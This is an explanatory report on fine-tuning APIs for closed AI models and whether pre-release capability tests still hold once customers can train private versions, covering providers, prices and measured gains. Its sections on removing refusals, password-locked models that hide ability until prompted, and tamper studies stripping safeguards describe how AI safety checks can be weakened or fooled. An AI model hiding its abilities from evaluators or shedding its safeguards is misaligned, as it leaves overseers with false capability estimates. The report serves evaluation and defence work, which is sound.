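# Fine-tuning APIs for closed AI models and the validity of capability evaluations

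## What a capability estimate claims and how fine-tuning can make it wrong

A fine-tuning API lets a customer train a private version of an AI model without receiving the model itself. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer uploads examples or a scoring rule, the developer or a cloud partner trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the new version over the internet. Companies buy the service to make a general model better at their own work, such as sorting insurance claims or drafting letters in a house style.

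Fine-tuning APIs also complicate safety testing. Developers of the most capable models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as in biology or computer intrusion, and use the results to choose safeguards. Customers fine-tune the model after those tests. A fine-tuned version may be able to do more than the tested model, or it may refuse less, and the test results cover neither change.

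### Weights, training and adapters

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but those of a closed-weight model stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner, and customers can use the model only through an interface.

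Pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and, according to Bengio and colleagues, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests without removing its ability to fulfil them. A fine-tuning API lets outsiders add their own round of post-training. They pay only for that round, though the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

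Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers the customer supplies. A hospital might upload 2,000 discharge notes with the billing codes its clerks assigned, and training would make the model more likely to give a new note the codes those clerks would choose.

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, using scores from a grader that the customer designs. A software firm might supply broken programs and a grader that awards a point whenever a repaired program passes its tests. Training reinforces the attempts that earned points, so nobody has to write a correct repair. RFT therefore suits customers who can recognise good answers but don't already have the ones they would need for SFT. Examples, tasks and graders from a single field are called domain data.

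Either method can change all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. With an adapter, the hospital's version would be the developer's ordinary model plus a small file, which the server loads when the hospital's requests arrive. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form, the adapter to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The amount the model's behaviour changes can't be judged from the size of the file. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for how well models withstand modification, counts LoRA among the methods that make such changes accessible.

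### What a test score claims

A capability estimate is a statement of how well a model can perform a task, inferred from tests under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may fail a problem when a tester simply asks it, but solve it when the tester gives it software tools, a better prompt or fifty attempts. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

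A little notation helps. Write S(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation e. That is what a test measures. Write R for the set of all pairs (M′, e′) that customers can reach, where M′ is a version of the model and e′ a way of using it. A release decision needs the highest score anywhere in R. The elicitation gap is the difference:

G = max S(M′, e′) − S(M, e), with the maximum taken over R.

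Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some hazardous skill, and the developer has set 60 as the score at which it must add stronger safeguards. The safety margin is 20 points. If the best version any customer could train would score 52, fine-tuning adds 12 points and the decision to release without stronger safeguards is still sound. If that version would score 65, fine-tuning adds 25 points, which exceeds the margin, and the developer has released the model under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

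Some of the gap G may have nothing to do with fine-tuning, since careless testing leaves a gap even when customers can only write prompts. The part that fine-tuning causes is the maximum over R minus the best score customers could get from the original M. As long as M stays on sale, this difference can be zero but not negative, because selling fine-tuning access only adds members to R. G itself can be negative if the developer tested with better tools, or fewer refusals, than any customer can obtain. A developer who wants an estimate to stay valid after selling fine-tuning access has to aim for a negative G.

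Published standards are already close to this formula. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. In its glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, with fine-tuned versions given as an example. Developers who sign the Code must be at least as able to elicit the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out when the Code was released in July 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims its tests at "the full capability" that an adversary could extract, and OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

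The OpenAI document is less clear about fine-tuning itself. It tells testers to match their elicitation to the access they expect users to have, but its example is fine-tuning a model whose weights the company will release, so it is unclear how the advice applies to a fine-tuning API. It also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can lead to an existing model being assessed again, provided the change makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". In practice this test is circular, because judging whether the report still applies requires already having a view of the gap between the reported capability and what fine-tuning can reach. A footnote adds that when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model below its "High" threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Fortune (2025)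 reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The footnote is reasonable if fine-tuning gains are usually small. That has to be judged from measured gains, which vary a great deal with the task and the data.

These passages date from April 2025 and may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review at each stage, in which the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access", so the newer wording at least mentions access by name.

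### Can anyone find the maximum?

A serious objection to this is that nobody knows how to compute the maximum. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do, and further fine-tuning or better tools could turn a failure into a success. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concedes that some way of improving the score will always exist, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough.

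The objection is right about an unlimited R, but it is weaker against the R that matters for misuse, which contains only what people can do with the access they have. The Google DeepMind paper limits its target in this way, to the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or computing time. A fine-tuning API makes part of that limit easier to specify, because the provider decides which models, methods and settings customers get.

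The customer's data is harder to bound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak to enable a serious cyberattack, treats supervised fine-tuning by the evaluator as evidence of adequate elicitation. But it notes that better demonstrations can produce better performance, and that training may fail to converge or to carry over to new cases. A specialist firm may well own better demonstrations than the developer's test team could write. The template's remedy is to set the capability threshold conservatively, which widens the safety margin. That seems the right response to a quantity the developer can estimate but not cap, though it works only if someone knows roughly how wide the margin needs to be.

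### Added ability and released ability

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a model something it lacked or by removing its refusals, and a test that detects one of these effects may miss the other. Suppose two models are given the harmless task of reading a discharge note and assigning the standard billing codes. Model A attempts every note but gets most of the codes wrong because it has learned too little of the coding system. Model B refuses every time because its refusal training covers anything that looks like a patient record. Wrong codes and refusals both earn no marks, so A scores 15 out of 100 and B scores 0. A reader who saw only the scores would think B was the weaker model.

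Model A lacks the ability, so fine-tuning has to add it. To find out how much ability fine-tuning could add, a tester must train A on coded notes and score it on notes held back from the training. Removing refusals would not help, since A already answers. Model B has the ability and fine-tuning only has to make it answer, so the tester needs a version of B that does not refuse. Many developers keep a helpful-only model for such purposes, which is an internal version that follows instructions and has had no refusal training.

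Suppose the helpful-only version of B scores 70, then 82 after training on coded notes. Removing refusals released 70 of those 82 points, and the training added 12. A tester who skipped the helpful-only version and trained the ordinary B on coded notes might see it reach 60, with some refusals left. That tester would wrongly attribute a 60-point gain to the domain data and would still underestimate B's maximum score.

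The standards cover released ability in more detail than added ability. The European Commission wants evaluators to have the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to spot refusals that artificially lower an estimate. OpenAI calls for a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals. On added ability, the standards do little more than list fine-tuning as one of several techniques, and they don't specify how much domain data a tester should use.

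In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers tried to study hidden ability by itself. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them to see whether the good performance would return without it. Because the researchers had planted the ability, they could count any shortfall as a failure of elicitation. Shortfalls are harder to identify in an ordinary commercial model, since nobody knows in advance what the model can do. The paper also states that this kind of fine-tuning does not help estimate gains from very large training runs that teach a model new abilities, which supports separating hidden abilities from new ones.

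Evaluators can also overestimate a modified model's capability if they measure only its compliance. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models and found that some scored as harmful on a measure of compliance despite having lost much of their general ability. They therefore counted a modification as successful only if it weakened the safeguards and left general ability largely intact. In their main comparison, they allowed a drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Because they studied open-weight models, their results do not show what a commercial service would permit. But fewer refusals do not show that a model has become more capable, whether it is open or commercial, so evaluators need to measure both refusals and ability.

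### Between prompting and open weights

Bengio and colleagues rank model access on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Fine-tuning through an API is the last step on the closed side, between ordinary API access and downloadable weights. Each of these three levels gives the customer a different R.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user changes | The text of a request | The parameters of a private version | Any parameters |
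| How long the change lasts | While the text stays in the request | While the provider hosts the version | Indefinitely |
| Who can see the training data | There is none | The provider | The user alone |
| What limits the training | Does not apply | The provider's rules and settings | The user's skill and hardware |
| What the provider can withdraw | The user's access | The version and the user's access | Nothing that users have already copied |

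Prompting leaves M as the developer tested it and varies only e′. The user can add instructions and examples, but they have to fit in the request and don't carry over to the next one. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, producing M′. The user can train on far more examples than a prompt would hold, and the change applies to every later request. A tester who has tried many prompts on M has therefore still not tested M′.

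The provider of a fine-tuning API keeps more control than a developer who releases open weights. It can inspect the training data, cap the length of a job, test the fine-tuned model and delete it. Hossain and colleagues note that some defences, such as altering the training process or repairing a model afterwards, require central control over fine-tuning, so they are mainly useful to commercial providers. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall weights after release, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once. The fix does not affect what customers have already obtained from the model. These controls reduce R only if the provider uses them, and anyone whose estimate relies on one of them should say so.

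### The questions for an assessor

Whether a particular estimate still holds depends on six questions. They come in this order because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which closed models can customers fine-tune, by what methods and on what terms? The answer sets the outer limits of R.
2. How much does domain data raise performance on tasks like the one in the estimate?
3. How far does fine-tuning weaken refusals, and did the original test count refusals as failures?
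4. How much of R does data screening remove? Data screening means automated or human checks on a customer's training data before or during a fine-tuning job.
5. What score does the model reach when evaluators have fine-tuning access themselves, and what margin does that leave?
6. Which later changes, in the model, the service or the available data, should lead the developer to test again?

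## Which closed models customers can fine-tune, and on what terms

In December 2026, customers can fine-tune closed models made by OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and at least until recently one made by Anthropic. Companies almost never offer fine-tuning of the strongest model they sell. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, while Google is extending its own. Some of the access is through cloud partners. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of an OpenAI model, and Amazon has offered it for an Anthropic model. An assessor who looks only at the developer's own service can therefore miss part of R, the set of model versions and ways of using them that are available to customers.

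| Seller and model | Method | Who may use it | Settings the customer controls | Distance from the developer's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | SFT | Active existing customers; new jobs end January 6, 2027 | Dataset, base model | GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025; OpenAI now sells GPT-6.1 |
| Microsoft: OpenAI's GPT-5 | RFT | Customers whom Microsoft approves | Tasks and feedback | GPT-5 dates from August 2025 |
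| Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash | SFT | All customers | Passes over the data, adapter size, learning rate, checkpoints | On sale since September 2026; four Gemini 4 models followed |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | SFT, RFT | All customers; RFT is a preview | As above for SFT; graders and thinking level for RFT | On sale since May 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | SFT | On the price list of August 2026 | As above for SFT | Two generations behind Gemini 4 |
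| Amazon: Nova 2 Lite | SFT, RFT | Bedrock and SageMaker customers | Vary by model | A tier below Nova 2 Pro |
| Amazon Nova Forge: Nova 2 Lite | Further pre-training, RFT | Approved subscribers, $100,000 a year | Starting checkpoint, data mix, graders | A tier below Nova 2 Pro |
| Amazon: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | Bedrock customers, on a list of June 2026 | Passes, batch size, learning rate | Dates from March 2024; Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 |

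### OpenAI opens and closes its service

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to supervised fine-tuning in August 2023. A year later it let any developer on a paid plan fine-tune GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). In 2025 it began selling reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning API on May 7, 2026, when it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model keeps working until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI is scheduled to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, so a customer who fine-tunes one of them on the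 last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

OpenAI tells developers that they can sometimes keep using a model after its retirement date by arranging dedicated capacity, but it doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned versions. Its list of upcoming retirements has no entry for o4-mini, so an assessor concerned with versions trained by RFT would have to ask OpenAI whether any still run.

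Shutting out new customers reduced the number of people who could reach the highest score in R, but it did not lower that score, since one remaining customer could still train the best version. This distinction will largely stop mattering for these models on January 14, when the originals and customers' fine-tuned versions go off sale.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its schedule or in the notice it added to the 2024 announcement. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who had received the news by e-mail guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The official notices don't confirm this, nor do they support reading the closure as a safety decision. OpenAI calls the service it is closing "self-serve" fine-tuning. In 2024 it invited customers who wanted other kinds of customisation to contact its staff, and the notices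 don't cover such private arrangements.

### GPT-5 through Microsoft

Later that month, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to "gated general availability" on Foundry, its cloud platform for AI models. Microsoft now supports the service as a finished product but approves each customer. Although OpenAI had started to withdraw training on GPT-4.1, some customers could still train a newer OpenAI model through Microsoft.

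Requiring approval limits who can get a fine-tuned GPT-5, but it doesn't by itself limit what an approved customer can train. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the approval criteria. It also describes the method as learning from human feedback, whereas RFT usually relies on a grader that the customer writes. An assessor should find out whether people or a program do the scoring, because a program can score far more attempts.

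OpenAI will retire GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026, according to its schedule, but Microsoft gave no end date for fine-tuned versions on Foundry.

### Google extends its service

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through a cloud service that it called Vertex AI until April 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the general release of SFT for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on October 19. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on November 20. Flash and Flash-Lite are Google's faster and cheaper tiers. The newest Pro model on Google Cloud's tuning price list in August 2026 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is two generations old.

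Google has also offered RFT in preview since June 15. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as the supported models. The customer supplies prompts and graders, which Google calls reward functions, and can combine up to 16 graders, each with its own weight. A grader can compare an attempt with a stored correct answer, have another Gemini model judge it, or run Python code. It can also send the attempt to a web service the customer has built, which lets the customer reward almost anything it can check automatically.

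Gemini 3 models can produce intermediate reasoning before an answer. SFT trains only on the answers, while RFT also trains the reasoning, at a minimal or a high setting. Google recommends hundreds to thousands of examples for SFT but only dozens to a few hundred prompts for RFT, so a customer with little data may still be able to train a model by RFT if it can write a good grader. Google also sells preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but the August price list included it only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

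Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between October 13 and November 18. As of November 23, it had not announced tuning for any of them.

### Amazon's own models and Anthropic's

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts models from several companies on its Bedrock service, including Amazon's own Nova models. AWS says customers can train Nova 2 Lite by SFT or RFT on Bedrock or on SageMaker, another AWS service for building models. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also listed the older Nova Pro, Lite and Micro.

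Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, gives customers access to checkpoints, or saved states of the model, from before, during and after its later stages of training, and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's at each stage. It also offers reinforcement fine-tuning with graders that run on the customer's own systems, and tools for setting custom safety guardrails, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). AWS told CNBC that a subscription costs $100,000 a year, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* also requires subscribers to get the Nova team's approval.

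At launch, Forge customers could start from Nova 2 Lite. They also got early access to Nova 2 Pro, but Amazon presented this as a head start in building applications, so it may not have included training the model.

A Forge customer can start from a checkpoint that Amazon saved before post-training, and therefore before refusal training. The resulting model doesn't quite fit the notation of the first section, where M′ was a version of the tested model M, because it isn't derived from M. Tests of the finished Nova 2 Lite don't describe such a model, whose abilities depend on both Amazon's pre-training and the customer's later training. An assessor has to treat the early checkpoints as separate members of R.

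It is harder to tell which Anthropic models customers can fine-tune. The AWS list of June 2026 contains only one, a version of Claude 3 Haiku dated March 2024. *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024), a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, explains how to train that model, but its sample code now names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base. Haiku 4.5's identifier is dated October 1, 2025, more than a year after the tutorial came out, so somebody must have changed the code later, perhaps while updating model names across the site. The code also sends the job to an AWS region in Virginia, although AWS offered Claude training only in Oregon.

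The AWS list is better evidence than the tutorial, because AWS runs the training. Google also sells access to many Claude models, but its August price list for tuning included none of them. Customers therefore probably cannot fine-tune any Anthropic model newer than Claude 3 Haiku. AWS may have changed its list since June, so anyone relying on it should check it again.

### How far tunable models trail the best

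In August 2024, OpenAI let customers fine-tune its leading general model, in a version only two weeks old. Its remaining fine-tuning customers now fine-tune models from 2024 and early 2025, while the company recommends GPT-6.1 models to people moving off GPT-5.

Google's release notes make it possible to measure the delay between a model's general release and the first tuning offer for it.

| Model | On general sale (2026) | First tuning offer (2026) | Delay |
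|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 7 | May 20, SFT preview | 13 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | June 15, RFT preview | 27 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | October 19, SFT for all customers | 90 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | November 20, SFT for all customers | 79 days |

As of November 23, Google Cloud had not announced fine-tuning for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which went on sale in July, or Gemini 3.7 Flash, which went on sale in August.

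Given these delays, the absence of tuning for Gemini 4 is weak evidence that Google will withhold it. Argon, the oldest of the four models, had been on sale for 41 days by November 23. If Google took as long with Argon as it did with 3.8 Flash, tuning would arrive on December 31. But Google has so far opened only the Flash and Flash-Lite tiers of Gemini 3 to tuning, so it may never open its larger models. The lag is a business decision that can change within weeks, so a developer who relies on it as a protection is taking a risk.

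The lag limits how much fine-tuning adds to the abilities customers can already buy. Suppose an older, tunable model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of a hazardous skill, and the provider's best model, which customers can only prompt, scores 55. If fine-tuning adds 10 points, the original score of 40 is too low an estimate for the tunable model, but customers still get nothing they couldn't get from the better model. If it adds 25 points, the tunable model scores 65, higher than the provider's best model.

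This comparison holds only if both models have the same safeguards, which they often won't. A developer that requires stronger safeguards above a certain score may have applied them only to its best model. Customers could then fine-tune the older model and get more practical help from it than from the best one, even though the older model still scores below 55.

### One job from upload to hosted model

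Suppose the hospital from the first section, which wants a model to assign billing codes, chooses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The steps below for running the fine-tuning job follow Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

1. The hospital writes a text file with one example on each line, consisting of a discharge note and the codes its clerks assigned. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The hospital can add a second file of notes that it keeps out of the training, to see how well the model handles new cases.
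2. It uploads the files to Google's cloud storage, names the new model, and chooses a base model and the region where the job will run.
3. It adjusts three training settings or accepts Google's defaults.
4. It starts the job. Google's machines train an adapter and, unless the hospital turns this off, save checkpoints along the way.
5. When the job has finished, Google puts the tuned model on an endpoint, which is an address to which the hospital's software sends requests. Earlier checkpoints can have endpoints of their own, so the hospital can compare them and keep the best.

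The first of the three settings is the number of epochs, or complete passes over the training file. More passes can help the model learn from each example, but with too many it may memorize the examples and do worse on new notes, which is called overfitting. Google sets the default based on the size of the file.

Adapter size determines how many parameters the job can train. A larger adapter can learn a more complex task but needs more data and time. For the Gemini 2.5 generation, Google Cloud allowed sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and also 16 for the Flash models. Google doesn't define the unit, but it appears to be the inner dimension of the two thin matrices in LoRA, which was 8 in the first section's example. If so, doubling the size doubles the number of trained parameters.

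The learning rate is the size of the adjustment that training makes at each step. Customers set a multiplier on Google's recommended rate, with a default of 1. Raising it makes training converge faster, and lowering it helps prevent overfitting. Google advises customers to leave all three settings at their defaults for a first job. The defaults are therefore a sensible first configuration for an assessor to test, but customers can try others, and the best version in R may come from a later job.

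Hershey's example for Bedrock has similar controls. The customer chooses the number of epochs, a learning rate multiplier and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. The example has no adapter setting, and the customer has to rent reserved capacity to run the finished model.

Limits on a single job do not cap total training. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains that customers can train a tuned Gemini model, or one of its checkpoints, again with more examples or more passes. Customers can also follow SFT with RFT, for example to teach a model the required format first and then improve its reasoning with a grader. An evaluator who runs one SFT job and one separate RFT job has therefore not tested the combinations available to customers.

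### What a job costs

Providers usually charge for training by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The number of training tokens is the number of tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs. If the hospital has 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains for three epochs, the job uses 3 million training tokens. At the $25 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024, the cost is:

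1,000 × 1,000 × 3 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $75.

The same job costs less on most Gemini models. At Google Cloud's August 2026 prices, it costs $75 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, $30 on 3.5 Flash and $9 on 3.1 Flash-Lite. An RFT job is harder to price in advance because Google charges for the tokens the model generates during the training phase, and their number depends on how long its attempts are.

Customers also pay to use the tuned model. Tuned GPT-4o cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at launch. Google charges 1.5 times the original model's price for tuned Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens in August 2026, so a tuned version cost $2.25 and $13.50.

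A small company can afford even a very large fine-tuning job. Google capped the training file for Gemini 2.5 models at 1 gigabyte, which at about four bytes per token is roughly 250 million tokens, or 250,000 examples as long as the hospital's. One pass over a file of that size on Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $6,250. Apart from the subscription to Nova Forge, then, price does little to limit R. These sums exclude the cost of the examples themselves. A hospital's clerks produce coded notes as part of their work, but a customer without such records would have to pay specialists to write them, which could easily cost more than the training.

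## How much domain data raises performance

Whether domain data is worth its price depends on how much it raises a model's score. Reported changes range from a loss to a gain of more than 90 points out of 100, and several of the best-known figures combine the effect of training with other effects. To apply a reported gain to another model or task, an assessor needs to know the base model, the data, the training method, the scores before and after training, and whether anything else changed between the two scores.

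In the notation of the first section, the gain from training M into M′ is S(M′, e) − S(M, e), with the same elicitation e for both models. Companies often announce S(M′, e′) − S(N, e) instead, where N is a competitor's model and e′ includes new software. That difference can be large even if the training did not improve M.

### Genie and Distyl

The start-up Cosine built Genie, a software engineering assistant, on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and OpenAI used Genie to advertise fine-tuning in August 2024. Genie solved 30.08% of the full SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, where a problem counts as solved if the project's own tests pass. The best earlier system had solved 19.27%. Genie also solved 43.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for faulty problems, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 30.08%.

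Cosine's *Technical Report* describes training on billions of tokens of data that recorded how engineers work, including how they find the relevant code before changing it. Published code mostly works, so the first version of Cosine's model, Genie, was trained on few examples of errors and was poor at recovering from its own mistakes. Cosine had that version attempt tasks with known solutions, added corrections of the failed attempts to the next training set, and repeated the process. At GPT-4o's list price, each billion training tokens would have cost $25,000, which a funded start-up can afford. But The Decoder reported that the base model was a non-public variant of GPT-4o, so ordinary customers couldn't have bought the same training job.

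Genie's lead of 10.8 points does not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the 19.27% came from a different system with its own software. Genie also works in a loop of planning, retrieving code, writing code and running it. Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* reports that the older GPT-4 scored 1.31% on its own and 12 to 15% inside an agent loop. The loop alone therefore added 11 to 14 points, about as much as Genie's whole lead. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, Cosine would have had to run the untuned model in Genie's loop, and it describes no such run. Genie also did not appear on the official leaderboard because Cosine declined to publish Genie's working steps, though it released the final outputs for others to check.

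The other success story in OpenAI's announcement is Distyl, a company that builds AI systems for large firms. Distyl used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, and came first on the BIRD-SQL benchmark with 71.83%, against 70.37% for the next system and 92.96% for people. OpenAI gives no score for Distyl's system with untuned GPT-4o, so here too the announcement doesn't show how much the training added.

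### What vendors and their customers report

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) comes closer to a proper comparison. Anthropic fine-tuned the model to moderate comments on internet forums, and its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. Tokens per query also fell by 85%, which suggests that the tuned model no longer needed long instructions and that the prompt changed along with the weights.

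In the same announcement, SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, reports a 73% increase in positive feedback and a 37% improvement in performance indicators for telecommunications tasks. An assessor can't convert these business results into a capability score.

Early customers who ran RFT on OpenAI's o4-mini reported gains, according to VentureBeat. Ambience Healthcare's model outperformed physicians by 12 points at assigning diagnosis codes, though this doesn't measure its improvement over untuned o4-mini. Harvey, a legal AI company, improved citation extraction by 20% and matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Milo gained 25 points on complicated scheduling tasks.

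SafetyKit reported that the F1 score of its model for enforcing content rules rose from 86% to 90%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the model's findings that are right, and R is recall, the share of the right answers it finds. This four-point gain is the smallest of these gains. All of them come from companies with good results to share, so they are weak evidence of what a typical fine-tuning job achieves.

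Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* reports failures as well as gains. Jesson, who works at TensorZero, which sells tools for this kind of work, compared o4-mini before and after RFT on three tasks. RFT helped with extracting names from text after only ten training examples and with command-line tasks after two training conversations, but it made the model worse at customer service. SFT, tested on GPT-4.1 mini instead, did better at customer service but worse than the baseline on command-line tasks. The ten-example RFT job cost $65.07, and SFT on the same examples cost $0.09.

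### The rare-disease gene task

OpenAI's December 2024 video *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* demonstrated RFT on a medical research problem. The model read which symptoms a patient had and did not have, then ranked the genes that might be responsible. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Charité hospital in Berlin had assembled the cases from hundreds of published reports. The training set contained about 1,100 of these cases.

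The grader gave full marks if the correct gene came first in the model's list, about 0.7 if it came second, and less the further down it appeared. OpenAI made sure that no gene was the correct answer in both the training and validation cases, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising which symptoms go with which gene.

Untuned o1-mini ranked the right gene first in 17% of about 200 test cases, compared with 25% for the larger o1 and 31% for the tuned o1-mini. The tuned model included the right gene somewhere in its list in up to 45% of cases, according to The Decoder. As far as the demonstration shows, the two o1-mini runs differed only in training, so they are far better evidence of the effect of fine-tuning than Genie is.

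With only 200 cases, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200), or about 3 points here. The 14-point gain over untuned o1-mini is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 6-point lead over o1 is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance. *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) gives that lead some support, because reinforcement learning brought an open 8-billion-parameter model level with a 70-billion-parameter one on a similar gene task.

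### Tuned and untuned models on the same medical tasks

Medical researchers have published some of the cleaner comparisons, because they often test a model with prompting before fine-tuning it. *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* measured how well GPT-4o mini finds the names of rare diseases in text. The model scored an F1 of 0.702 with instructions alone, 0.776 with solved examples in the prompt, and 0.837 after fine-tuning. The prompted scores are the best across all the prompts the researchers tried, which is fair to the untuned model. Fine-tuning added 6.1 points over the better prompted score. Comparing it with instructions alone would give a gain of 13.5 points, but more than half of that comes from better prompting.

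*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* reports how well GPT-4o sorts messages from patients. The model judged urgency correctly 90% of the time with examples in the prompt and 97.50% after fine-tuning. Its accuracy at judging whether a message should count as single or multiple rose from 54% to 95.95%. The tuned scores come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on nine-tenths of the data and test on the rest. The before and after runs therefore differ slightly in procedure, but that can't explain a gain of 42 points.

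The largest gain is on a task similar to the hospital's in the earlier sections. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* tested GPT-4o mini on turning descriptions of illness into exact diagnosis codes. On descriptions with several conditions, the model scored 3.43% before fine-tuning, 10.90% after a first round, and 94.07% after an enhanced second round. A tester who stopped after the first round would have measured a gain of about 7 points and missed another 83.

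| Task | Base model | Training | Before | After | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (Genie) | Non-public GPT-4o variant | SFT, billions of tokens | 19.27%, by another system | 30.08% | Model and agent software |
| Database queries (Distyl) | GPT-4o | SFT | No untuned score | 71.83% | Unknown |
| Comment moderation | Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | 81.5% | 99.6% | Probably the prompt |
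| Gene ranking | o1-mini | RFT, about 1,100 cases | 17% | 31% | Nothing reported |
| Names of rare diseases | GPT-4o mini | SFT | F1 of 0.776 | F1 of 0.837 | Examples in the prompt |
| Single or multiple messages | GPT-4o | SFT | 54% | 95.95% | Examples in the prompt, test procedure |
| Codes for several conditions | GPT-4o mini | SFT, two rounds | 3.43% | 94.07% | Nothing reported |

None of these tasks is dangerous, and an assessor shouldn't assume that a hazardous skill would improve by the same amount. The pattern of gains may generalize better than their size. Gains were largest where the untuned model failed because it didn't know a code list or a clinic's way of sorting messages, and smaller where it could already do most of the task.

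### What SFT and RFT each change

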